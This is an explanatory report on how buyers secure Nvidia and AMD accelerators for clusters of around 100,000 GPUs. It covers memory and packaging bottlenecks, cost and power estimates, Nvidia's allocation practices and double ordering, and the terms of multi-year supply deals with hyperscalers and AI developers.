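# How organisations obtain AI accelerators for very large clusters: supply agreements, memory and storage shortages, and the position of national developers

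## What a cluster of 100,000 GPUs contains and who makes the parts

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. Training a leading model takes far more of this arithmetic than one chip can do in a useful time, so developers connect tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators into a cluster. Nvidia, the American market leader, and its rival AMD call their accelerators GPUs (graphics processing units, after their original use). Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon designs Trainium.

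One to three firms control each of the hardest steps in manufacturing accelerators, and customers have reserved much of their output in advance. A buyer who wants 100,000 accelerators therefore needs an allocation, which is a share of scarce output that a supplier assigns to one customer for a given period. Because accelerators are useless without memory, storage and much else, someone also has to secure all of those for the same date.

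### The parts and their makers

An accelerator calculates only as fast as data reaches it. A computer's fast working memory is DRAM, which loses its contents when the power goes off. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is an expensive form of DRAM in which a stack of memory chips has a very wide connection to the processor beside it. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, count more than a thousand wires between a processor and a single stack of HBM3E, the generation before the current one. An ordinary circuit board can't carry wiring that dense, so the memory and processor have to share a package, on top of a connecting layer called an interposer. The process of joining them is called advanced packaging, and nearly all high-end accelerators use TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate).

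The cluster also contains ordinary processors (CPUs), which prepare work for the accelerators and have their own DRAM, the server memory. Data that must survive a power cut goes onto NAND flash, the chips inside solid-state drives, or onto nearline hard drives, which are slower and cheaper and hold bulk data that must stay online. Nvidia now sells most of this as a rack-scale system, a cabinet of parts designed to work as one computer. Its current model, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs.

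| Part or step | Main firms |
|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, AMD, Google (with Broadcom), Amazon (with Marvell and Alchip), Huawei in China |
| Logic wafers | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Server DRAM | Samsung, SK hynix, Micron, CXMT in China |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with some work at SPIL and Amkor |
| NAND flash | Samsung, SK hynix, Micron, Kioxia, SanDisk |
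| Nearline hard drives | Seagate, Western Digital, Toshiba |
| Boards and racks | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn, Pegatron, Inventec |
| Complete systems under their own brand | Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro |

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, dominates the supply of both wafers and packaging. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, assumes in the *Methodology* for its chip component estimates that TSMC has 85 to 95 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips. The three companies that make HBM are also the three largest makers of ordinary DRAM, so a shortage of one kind of memory tends to spread to the other.

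### From silicon wafer to running rack

The route of one GPU runs as follows. The timings up to the finished accelerator are Epoch's.

1. TSMC forms the logic dies, the parts that calculate, on 12-inch silicon wafers. Each wafer yields dozens of usable dies and leaves the factory about ten weeks before the finished accelerator ships.
2. Technicians test the wafer and cut it into separate dies, which takes one to four weeks.
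3. Meanwhile SK hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the DRAM dies, stacks them on a base chip and sends the finished HBM to the packaging plant.
4. TSMC mounts the logic dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer and attaches the whole to a substrate. Packaging, final assembly and testing together take about eight weeks.
5. A contract manufacturer puts two GPUs and one CPU on a board, which Nvidia calls a superchip.
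6. A rack builder fits 36 of these boards into a cabinet and adds switches, power supplies and liquid cooling.
7. The data-centre operator connects the rack to electricity, coolant, storage and the network that links it to the other racks.

Packaging cannot begin until the HBM arrives, so a late memory delivery holds up logic dies that TSMC has already finished. A failed package is also expensive, because the good memory and logic inside it may both be scrapped.

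The later stages of the supply chain are less constrained, and board assembly is unlikely to delay a buyer by a year. Nvidia names some thirty system builders and software and storage partners for Vera Rubin, and cites more than 350 factories in 30 countries. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs about 50,000 superchip boards. According to Nvidia's *Built in Fort Worth*, Wistron's new Texas plant alone is building up to tens of thousands of boards a month, though that output is split between Rubin and the previous generation.

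How long the last step, installation, takes depends on how ready the site is. Nvidia says a conventional installation takes about six months, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (Park (박), 2026), a report for the Korean outlet iNews24. Nvidia and Foxconn plan to sell containers with seven racks already inside, which Nvidia says could cut that to as little as 14 days where the ground, power and water are ready. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need 199 of these containers.

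### Quantities for 100,000 Rubin GPUs

At 72 GPUs per rack, 100,000 GPUs need 1,389 racks. Nvidia's specification lists 288 GB of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, and twelve chips in each GPU package. Park reports eight HBM4 stacks per GPU, which works out to 36 GB per stack. Counting each stack as one chip leaves four chips of Nvidia's own, so the two accounts are consistent.

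| Item | Per rack | In 1,389 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPUs | 72 | about 100,000 |
| HBM4 stacks | 576 | about 800,000 |
| HBM4 capacity | 20.7 TB | 28.8 petabytes |
| Vera CPUs | 36 | about 50,000 |
| Server memory | up to 54 TB | up to 75 petabytes |

The last row gives an upper limit. TechNews' *記憶體太貴了！輝達正降低 Vera Rubin NV72 機櫃平台記憶體容量減少成本* (2026) reports that, according to the broker GF Securities, Nvidia is sharply reducing the memory in these racks because memory is expensive and still in short supply. Shared storage for training data and saved copies of the model is additional.

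Estimates of the electricity needed for 100,000 GPUs range from 250 to 435 megawatts. The lowest comes from Nvidia's figure of 40,000 GPUs per 100 megawatts. That leaves only 180 kilowatts per rack with everything included, while analysts at the research firm Bernstein put the rated power of the rack alone at 220 kilowatts, so Nvidia's figure must be based on racks that run below their rating. Bernstein's calculation, which Bu (卜) sets out in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, is that racks take about 78 percent of a site's power, so a gigawatt supports some 3,557 of them. On that basis, the 1,389 racks needed for 100,000 GPUs would use about 390 megawatts. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows 5 megawatts for every 1,152 GPUs, or roughly 435 megawatts in total. A planner applying for a grid connection would be wise to start from the higher figures.

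The cost is less certain, mainly because memory prices have changed so quickly. In June 2026, Bernstein estimated it at $9.1 million per rack, including $3.96 million for GPUs, at $55,000 each, and about $3.2 million for memory and storage. An earlier Morgan Stanley estimate, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*, was $7.8 million per rack, with memory making up about a quarter of the total. For 1,389 racks, the total is $12.6 billion using Bernstein's estimate and $10.8 billion using Morgan Stanley's.

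Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about memory prices. Bernstein priced HBM4 at its 2027 forecast of $53 per gigabyte, although the going rate when it made the estimate was about $16.60. Over 28.8 petabytes, that difference adds a little more than $1 billion.

Racks also need a building, transformers, chillers and land. Bernstein adds $15 billion per gigawatt for these, which brings the cluster to about $18.5 billion. Two rougher methods bracket that figure:

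- Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre estimates uses $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the power that the computing equipment itself can draw. That gives about $13 billion. Epoch applies the same rate to every generation of hardware, however, so it doesn't pick up this year's memory prices.
- Nvidia told investors in 2025 that a gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). At 390 megawatts that is $20 billion to $23 billion. Bernstein thought at the time that Nvidia was looking ahead to later, dearer generations.

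A range of $13 billion to $23 billion is therefore defensible, and Bernstein's $18.5 billion is probably the best single estimate, because its analysts priced this rack part by part. Electricity would cost about $500 million a year at a fairly high 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with about $3.1 billion a year in depreciation over six years, so the cluster would cost nearly as much idle as in use.

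### How large that is in late 2026

Colossus 1, now owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, was the largest GPU cluster in the world in September 2024. It had the computing power of 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip at the time. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since.

The number of chips in a cluster has become a poor guide to its computing power because newer chips are much faster. Epoch converts chip counts into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the number format common in training, by that of an H100. A Rubin GPU reaches 17.5 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) against 1.979 for the H100, so it counts as about 8.8 H100s, and 100,000 Rubins count as roughly 884,000.

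| Site | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| *100,000 Rubin GPUs* | *884,000* | *about 350 MW* |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 769,000 | 636 MW |

The figures for existing sites come from Epoch AI. The row in italics applies Epoch's 14 percent allowance for other computing equipment to Bernstein's figure of 220 kilowatts per rack.

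A buyer who could switch on 100,000 Rubins today would own the third-largest known AI site in the world, using about two-fifths of Abilene's power. This ranking is uncertain because Epoch AI works largely from satellite images and permits, and estimates that its list covers only about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). According to the same page, one site may serve many users and jobs at once, so the largest site may not be running the largest training run.

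The largest companies now routinely add 100,000 GPUs at a time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes at each site, lists a single addition of 100,800 Nvidia B300 chips, the generation before Rubin, at Abilene on 1 November 2026. That addition comes with 206 megawatts of power and an estimated cost of $7.8 billion. The log also projects 196,800 Rubin GPUs and 202,000 B300s at one site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa.

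A cluster's delivery date matters about as much as its number of chips. A cluster of 100,000 Rubins would rank third today, but Epoch projects that by October 2027 the Goodnight site will have about 2 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what those Rubins provide.

### The scarcest part sets the date

The parts of an accelerator don't substitute for one another. Eight HBM stacks go into every Rubin package, and a buyer with spare logic dies can't use them to make up for seven. The number of GPUs that can leave the packaging plant in any period is therefore

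*finished GPUs = the smallest of (sets of logic dies, HBM stacks ÷ 8, packaging slots)*

If TSMC had logic dies and packaging capacity ready for all 100,000 GPUs, but the memory makers delivered only 720,000 of the 800,000 stacks needed, the buyer would get 90,000 GPUs. Paying TSMC for more wafers would not raise that number, and the logic dies for the other 10,000 GPUs would go unused. Shortages of other parts can also limit the cluster's size, such as when racks lack CPUs or data halls lack transformers.

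Nvidia appears to stockpile high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In January 2026 it held $3.8 billion of raw materials, and Epoch assumes that the part meant for data-centre GPUs was mainly HBM, reasoning that a firm buys its scarcest input before it needs it. Nvidia does not publish the breakdown, but the assumption is consistent with the fact that production cannot start without memory.

The amount of memory in each rack can vary. If the GF Securities account is right, Nvidia is responding to the shortage by reducing it, and Nvidia's specification allows this for server memory by listing the capacity as "up to" a given figure. The scarcest part also changes from year to year. Packaging was previously the main worry, but Bernstein's analysts name the low-power DRAM that serves the Vera CPUs as a possible future bottleneck.

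The supply of GPUs sometimes depends on a firm that no GPU buyer deals with. Hanmi was SK hynix's only supplier of bonding machines, which stack the layers of HBM, until SK hynix placed a large order with a competitor in the autumn of 2024. In April 2025, before the new machines had arrived, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK hynix's factories. Patel and colleagues judged that within months, perhaps weeks, SK hynix would have been unable to ship its main products without the engineers, and that Samsung and Micron could not quickly have replaced the lost supply. A small order from SK hynix persuaded Hanmi to send the engineers back.

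The whole supply chain now produces a little over 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, according to Park, which is about 72,000 GPUs and 576,000 HBM stacks. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs therefore takes about six weeks of Nvidia's entire output of its newest system. The large cloud companies are competing for the same output, and Nvidia's revenue from data-centre customers was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026. The 1,389 racks needed for the cluster would cost roughly a tenth of that.

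## How Nvidia divides its chips among buyers

Nvidia's customers want more GPUs than it can supply, so it must decide which customers get chips, how many and when. In August 2026 its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling the following year, but that limited supply would hold revenue growth to about 70 percent. Nvidia raised its outlook to roughly 75 percent in November (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). On 1 December Kress repeated the new figure and said that demand still exceeded supply (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return*).

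### The size of the shortfall

Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, puts the unmet demand at more than $100 billion. Martin multiplies $411 billion, financial analysts' average forecast for Nvidia's fiscal year ending in January 2027, by the difference between the two growth rates.

| | August outlook | November outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Base year | $411 billion | $411 billion |
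| Next year if revenue doubled | $822 billion | $822 billion |
| Next year with limited supply | $699 billion (+70%) | $719 billion (+75%) |
| Shortfall | $123 billion | $103 billion |

The November column uses the same base as the August one so that the two are comparable. Nvidia's latest quarter beat expectations, so the base is probably higher now, and every extra $10 billion in it adds $2.5 billion to the gap. The doubling is also uncertain. Kress said that forecasts "point to our growth doubling", which Martin takes to mean that revenue would double, and forecasts don't commit customers to buying anything.

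At Bernstein's price per rack, the shortfall would pay for eight to ten clusters of 100,000 Rubin GPUs. Nvidia seems to be cutting some customers much more than others. Equal cuts would give each customer 85 to 88 percent of what it had forecast, but in October 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that customers were getting far less than they wanted, according to the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn. One of his examples was a 2-gigawatt project in Australia, worth about $80 billion, that Nvidia was struggling to supply. Chinese buyers of the RTX Pro 5500, a GPU that complies with US export rules, may face the deepest cut. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* relays a claim that they will get about $700 million worth.

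### From forecast to delivery slot

In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang described how the queue works, covering the forecast, the order and the readiness of the site. The remaining steps are inferred from what a purchase of this size involves.

1. The customer gives Nvidia a forecast of how many GPUs it will need and when. Huang called this "job number one", because chips and data centres both take a long time to build. Nvidia has to book wafers and memory long before it ships anything, so a buyer who arrives without a forecast is asking for chips that nobody planned to make.
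2. The customer places a purchase order. A forecast does not hold a place in the queue, and Huang was blunt that talking to Nvidia does not either. After that, the rule is "first in, first out".
3. The customer shows that its site will be ready. If the building is late, or other components are missing, Nvidia may serve someone else first. Huang presented this as a way to keep Nvidia's own output moving. For 100,000 Rubins the evidence would have to include about 390 megawatts of power, which can easily take longer to arrange than the chips.
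4. The customer shows that it can pay. Huang did not mention a credit check, but the racks for such a cluster cost about $12.6 billion, and few young companies can raise that on their own name. Nvidia sometimes helps by investing in the customer or by providing a backstop, which is a promise to pay if a renter or borrower does not.
5. The two sides settle on a generation of chip. Nvidia plans to follow Rubin with Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, so a customer near the back of the queue may do better to order the next model. A customer in a hurry can take the previous one, as the November addition at Abilene illustrates. Each generation needs its own power and cooling arrangements, so changing the choice late is expensive.
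6. Nvidia assigns delivery slots. A large order normally arrives in instalments, and the date that matters to the buyer is when the last of them is running.

The last step, collecting the chips, can take longer than all the others. At the current output of about 72,000 Rubin GPUs a month, a buyer receiving a tenth would need 14 months to collect 100,000, and a buyer receiving a twentieth would need 28. Rising production will shorten both waits, but being first in the queue helps little if the buyer's monthly share is small.

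### Sales channels and lead times

Buyers get Nvidia's chips in three main ways. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, agree quantities directly with Nvidia, and contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta build the racks. Most businesses buy complete servers from Dell, HPE, Supermicro and similar firms, often through a reseller that also installs them. Everyone else rents from either a hyperscaler or a neocloud, a smaller cloud company whose main business is renting out accelerators. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Dwarkesh Patel that most of the Nvidia chips at Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle serve those companies' outside customers.

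Executives at server makers say that Nvidia keeps control over which AI clouds get chips, according to Le Fil IA's *Nvidia garde la main sur l'attribution de ses puces aux clouds d'IA* (2026). This is an automated French summary, dated 29 November 2026, of a newsletter from the technology news outlet The Information. If the executives are right, cloud companies that buy through a server maker still depend on Nvidia's allocation. A neocloud that Dell turns away for lack of supply will then probably be turned away by Supermicro too, at least for a big order.

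For smaller orders the choice of seller matters a great deal. The lead time is the time between a firm order and delivery, and Martin collected these examples in September 2026:

| Purchase | Lead time | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems for a large business's own premises | 8 to 12 months | An unnamed director at a large reseller |
| Servers from Dell, MSI and others | 12 to 16 weeks | Richard Rudometkin, International Computer Concepts |
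| Certain Supermicro models | About two weeks | Richard Rudometkin, International Computer Concepts |

Rudometkin attributes the two-week figure to Supermicro buying stock in advance and carrying the risk of not selling it. That helps a buyer who needs a few racks of whatever is in the warehouse, but not a buyer of 100,000 Rubins, since no server maker is likely to have that many in stock. The figures are also individual sellers' recollections and cover different products, so they do not give an average.

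Several start-ups that used to lease computing capacity and resell it have begun buying their own chips because they found it harder to rent enough capacity, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* (2026). This adds to the number of buyers asking for an allocation.

### Fairness and favourites

Huang has promised for years to allocate Nvidia's chips fairly, including in February 2024, when the company's quarterly revenue was $22 billion. Fortune (2024) explained that customers had to believe this promise because a customer who suspects favouritism may order more than it needs or buy from one of Nvidia's competitors. That September, Fortune described customers as treating supply as a zero-sum game, in which every chip one received put a rival at a disadvantage.

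Huang made his most specific commitments in the April 2026 interview, where he said that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder and that a quoted price stands even if demand "goes through the roof". He rejected the suggestion that Nvidia steers scarce chips to neoclouds to keep them in business. He also denied the well-known story that Larry Ellison of Oracle and Elon Musk begged for GPUs over dinner. He said the dinner took place, but that the two men only had to place an order.

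Yet in the same conversation Huang said that CoreWeave, the largest of the neoclouds, would not exist without Nvidia's support, and that Nscale and Nebius would not be where they are. When Dwarkesh Patel asked how the two claims fit together, Huang replied that these companies come to Nvidia with a business plan and some expertise, and that Nvidia invests if they need it. He addressed funding but not chip allocation, though the two are hard to separate. A company with Nvidia's money or backstop can sign for a site and place its order earlier than a rival still looking for a lender. It then gets its chips earlier too, even if Nvidia strictly follows "first in, first out".

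Several outsiders think that Nvidia favours neoclouds on purpose:

- The chip analyst Dylan Patel, lead author of *Scaling the Memory Wall*, argues that Huang is bankrolling neoclouds to create a "multipolar world". This is the summary in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*. The motive is plausible, because Google and Amazon buy Nvidia's chips while designing their own.
- Huang keeps a close watch on which clouds get chips, according to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* (2026), the late-November newsletter that Le Fil IA summarised. The summary adds a reason, which is that Nvidia needs clouds that stay loyal to it instead of moving to AMD or to Google's TPUs.
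- The Wall Street Journal reported that Huang stepped up financing for smaller clouds after some large ones found Nvidia's hardware too expensive, just as an "avalanche" of wafers and memory was about to arrive. Tangermann (2026), in *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose*, passes on speculation that the shortage was therefore artificial.

The last of these claims goes far beyond its evidence. Financing new buyers before a large delivery is consistent with holding back supply, but a company that expected to have more chips and wanted to sell them would do the same. The general claim that Nvidia chooses its customers strategically is better supported, because the server makers' executives see allocations first-hand and Huang's own description of CoreWeave also supports it.

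Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), calls Huang an "unreliable narrator" who is promoting Nvidia's interests. The "first in, first out" claim would be easy to test by comparing order dates with delivery dates, but neither Nvidia nor its customers have published a list of both. Until someone does, a buyer would be sensible to assume that the rule holds for ordinary orders but that Nvidia makes exceptions.

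The promise about prices has also come under some strain. Resellers told Martin in September that they were preparing for Nvidia to charge more, and server makers expect an increase of about 17 percent, according to a headline from The Information that Le Fil IA carries. Raising the price for everyone is different from auctioning chips to the highest bidder, and Nvidia is paying far more for memory than it did a year ago, but a higher price still excludes the buyers with the least money.

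Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is the most awkward case for Nvidia. It recorded $13.3 billion of contracts for Nvidia hardware, according to International Business Times (2026), relaying Reuters. That is slightly more than the racks for 100,000 Rubins would cost, yet few people outside the industry had heard of the company. The US government is investigating a former Megaspeed executive who knew Huang, on suspicion of passing information to China. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026), Huang called Nvidia's dealings with the firm "normal and not unusual" and said that Nvidia had counted every GPU it deployed. Nothing published so far establishes that Megaspeed received chips ahead of its turn.

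Nvidia also doesn't fully control where its chips end up. It says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Bloomberg traced $787 million of Nvidia chips that Megaspeed imported afterwards, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### What a $5 billion order is worth to Nvidia

An order of $5 billion would make almost any other supplier rearrange its year. At Bernstein's price it buys about 550 Vera Rubin racks, or nearly 40,000 GPUs. Against Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre revenue, it comes to

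*$5 billion ÷ $107.6 billion = 4.6 percent of one quarter's data-centre sales.*

Even that figure overstates the order's importance, because the buyer would probably take delivery over several quarters. Spread over a year, the order is worth $1.25 billion a quarter, or 1.2 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Nvidia's five largest customers bring in about 60 percent of its business, a figure Dwarkesh Patel put to Huang, who did not dispute it. If the same share holds for data centres, each of them spends an average of $13 billion every quarter, about ten times the order's quarterly value.

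Nvidia could also easily replace the order, because it already expects a shortfall of $103 billion, equal to about twenty unfilled orders of $5 billion. In an ordinary market, most of a large customer's power comes from the threat to walk away, but that threat has little effect while the shortage lasts.

Buyers can still have some bargaining power. If the server makers are right about loyalty, Nvidia has a reason to keep a customer that could realistically build its cluster from TPUs or AMD chips. A buyer with a finished building and a live power connection also has an advantage, because Nvidia can ship to it as soon as another customer's site falls behind. For an organisation with only $5 billion to spend, having the site ready is likely to help more than haggling over the price. A 100,000-GPU order would give a buyer more influence, since it would make up nearly 12 percent of a quarter's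 sales if delivered all at once, but it would still be smaller than what one of the five largest customers spends in an average quarter.

### Double ordering

Buyers who expect Nvidia to fill only part of their orders have a reason to order more chips than they need. They can inflate a single order, or place the same order with Dell, Supermicro and a neocloud, accept whichever delivers first and cancel the rest. The industry calls both practices double ordering, and both make demand look larger than it is.

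Suppose that customers need 100 GPUs between them and that Nvidia can make 85. In the first round they order 100, and each gets 85 percent of its order. In the next round they order 118, hoping to end up with 100. Nvidia can still make only 85, so it fills 72 percent of each order. If they adjust again, they order 138. The apparent shortage has risen from 15 GPUs to 53, although nobody needs more than before. It disappears just as quickly when supply catches up, because customers then cancel their extra orders.

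Customers' forecasts imply $822 billion of Nvidia sales next year, while the November outlook allows for $719 billion. If customers had inflated their forecasts by only 14 percent, supply would already match what they really need. Nvidia would be badly exposed if it mistook inflated forecasts for real demand, because its commitments to suppliers rose by nearly $250 billion in a single quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*.

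A vendor can look for false demand in several ways. It can ask server makers to name the final customer and check whether the same project appears under two sellers. Nvidia is well placed to do this if it approves the allocations to clouds. A vendor can also compare the order with the site's power supply. A company that wants 100,000 Rubins but has only 200 megawatts can use about half of them. It can count the chips already delivered, as Huang says Nvidia did at Megaspeed. Finally, it can ask for a deposit or a commitment that the buyer cannot cancel, because padding an order is less attractive when it costs money.

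Huang's other remedy is to tell customers how much supply there is, which Wallstreetcn says he does so that they do not suspect Nvidia of short-changing them. This should help with customers who pad their orders out of distrust. It may encourage those who pad because they expect to receive only part of what they order, since a published fill rate lets them calculate how much to add.

Signs that some buyers took on too much began to appear in the last weeks of November:

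- Sellers of Nvidia servers have unsold stock and rental rates are falling, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* (2026).
- Brokers say that some AI start-ups are quietly trying to pass on servers they had committed to rent, as The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* (2026) relates.
- Anthropic has handed back chips that it was renting, and SpaceX has cut its rent for Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Rubin, from $15.50 to about $11. Both details come from Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*.

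The Information's *AI Stocks' Big Worry* (2026) describes a chip glut as investors' main fear. Kress said on 1 December, after most of these reports, that demand still exceeds supply. Her statement is compatible with the reports because the surplus is in capacity for rent, some of it older chips, while the shortage is in new systems, where memory supply limits how many Nvidia can ship. Parekh attributes part of the surplus to new US limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres. A buyer could rent Blackwells cheaply this month and still wait a year for Rubins.

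The shortage of new systems is probably real, but the figure of $100 billion or more is less certain because it rests on forecasts that customers had reasons to inflate. Nvidia's next quarterly filing might have helped clarify this, since such filings report inventory and purchase commitments. Nvidia has missed the filing deadline because of weaknesses in its internal financial controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026).

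### Huang's resignation and return

Much of the evidence about allocation concerns Huang personally, so his departure could have changed the process. Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that he had resigned, after what its board called personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. Kress became interim chief executive. The board expected customer commitments to continue without interruption. On 17 November Kress told investors that it was "business as usual", and she said in a television interview that hyperscalers still wanted more capacity and that customers were staying, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Interim CEO Says Hyperscalers Still Want More Computing Capacity* (2026).

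Kress held the post for eleven days. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November by a unanimous board vote, and Kress continued as chief financial officer. No customer or supplier has reported a change in how Nvidia allocated chips during that time, and there was little time for one. Turning a wafer into a finished accelerator takes ten weeks, so Nvidia had probably assigned the GPUs it delivered in mid-November long before Huang left.

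The affair may have a more lasting effect on who can buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's board has set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and national security risks, and the company is looking for its first chief compliance officer. An independent investigation of Huang's conduct is still under way. A little-known cloud company in South-East Asia that wants $13 billion of GPUs should now expect many more questions about who will use them, and checking the answers will take time even if its order was first in the queue.

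## Multi-year agreements between chip vendors and their largest customers

The largest customers sign agreements that cover several years of deliveries. These let the vendor book wafers and memory early and give the customer a claim on chips before they are made. Announcements of these deals usually lead with a very large number of chips or gigawatts. The customer and vendor prefer to keep secret the terms that determine how much of that total one must buy and the other must deliver.

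Two companies have had to publish more than usual about these agreements. AMD gave the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) the main terms of its 2025 deal with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed a prospectus for its share sale in October 2026 that describes what it owes its suppliers and when it can cancel.

### What the contract fixes and what it leaves open

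The volume can be a number of chips or an amount of electrical power. AMD's deal with OpenAI is for 6 gigawatts, so the number of GPUs depends on how much power each future model draws. The delivery window is often a year or two wide, and later purchase orders set the exact weeks. Some contracts name a product generation, at least for the first deliveries. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), OpenAI's first gigawatt consists of MI450-series GPUs, while the rest can be any of AMD's Instinct line, so OpenAI does not have to buy an outdated chip in the later years.

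Companies guard the price most closely. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Anthropic blacked out the price per pod, a large group of linked chips, in the contracts it published. A fixed price is risky for one side or the other when memory prices are so volatile. The difference between the two HBM4 prices in Bernstein's estimate, $16.60 and $53 per gigabyte, adds up to about $10,500 for each Rubin GPU. A formula that passes memory costs on to the buyer would protect the vendor, so an organisation negotiating a multi-year deal should expect Nvidia or AMD to ask for one.

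An agreement may also cover CPUs and networking, and it may require prepayment, which helps the vendor pay its own suppliers. The published terms of the largest deals include little about prepayment. In one case the vendor gives the customer credit instead, as Broadcom lets Anthropic defer up to $42 billion in chip rent.

The minimum purchase and the cancellation clause determine how much of the announced total the buyer must purchase. A 6-gigawatt agreement with a 1-gigawatt minimum commits the buyer to 1 gigawatt, and the other 5 are only planned. If the buyer can cancel on 90 days' notice, the vendor can count on little more than 90 days of payments.

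### Letters of intent, framework agreements and purchase orders

A letter of intent records what two companies hope to agree on. It normally creates no duty to buy or sell, although clauses on secrecy or exclusive negotiation may be binding. A framework agreement sets the rules for later orders, such as price, warranty and remedies for late delivery. Both sides must follow those rules, but the customer may be free to order nothing. A purchase order names a product, quantity, price and date, and once the vendor accepts it, the customer owes the money.

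Contracts often mix these forms. OpenAI's agreement with AMD, for example, is a framework for 6 gigawatts with a firm commitment to the first gigawatt. Only a purchase order holds a place in Nvidia's queue, so an organisation with a signed letter of intent for 100,000 GPUs has not yet reserved any.

### Amazon and Meta

In March 2026 Nvidia and Amazon confirmed a deal for one million GPUs. Yang's *Nvidia and AWS strike massive GPU supply deal through 2027* reports that deliveries run from 2026 through 2027 and that the deal includes networking equipment and chips that use technology from the start-up Groq. The companies did not disclose the financial terms. Capacity's *Nvidia inks deal to supply 1 million chips to AWS by 2027* (2026) calls the million chips "AI processors", so some of them may not be GPUs in the usual sense.

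Later in the year Amazon said that demand had exceeded its expectations and that it "now plans to deploy" two million more Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028. The wider collaboration includes 100,000 GPUs for US government work. Yang describes the March deal as a purchase, so Amazon has probably committed to buying much of the first million. The later announcement contains only plans, with no price, minimum or right to cancel. Amazon does not say how many GPUs have arrived.

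Amazon's plan for two million GPUs over 24 months requires about 83,000 a month. The whole supply chain currently makes about 72,000 GPUs a month for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, so Nvidia could not meet the plan from that output even if it supplied no other customer. It will have to raise production sharply or fill part of the order with other models.

Amazon also plans to use Nvidia's interconnect and custom memory technology with its own Trainium chips, so future versions of Trainium may depend on Nvidia.

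Meta signed its own multiyear agreement with Nvidia in February 2026. DIGITIMES's *Meta locks in millions of Nvidia GPUs and CPUs* describes "millions" of chips, with CPUs and networking included. Neither company has published a price, yearly quantity or minimum, so outsiders can't tell how many of those chips Meta is obliged to buy.

AMD said in March that it would begin shipping for the first gigawatt of its agreement with Meta in the second half of 2026. By November, Meta was running its first Helios racks, AMD's competitor to the Vera Rubin NVL72, according to Kovar (2026) in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*.

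### OpenAI's agreements with Nvidia and AMD

NVIDIA (2025) announced a letter of intent with OpenAI on 22 September 2025. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia said it "intends to invest up to $100 billion" in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt went into service. The first gigawatt was to use Vera Rubin and start up in the second half of 2026. The companies hoped to settle the details within weeks, so neither the deployment nor the investment was binding yet.

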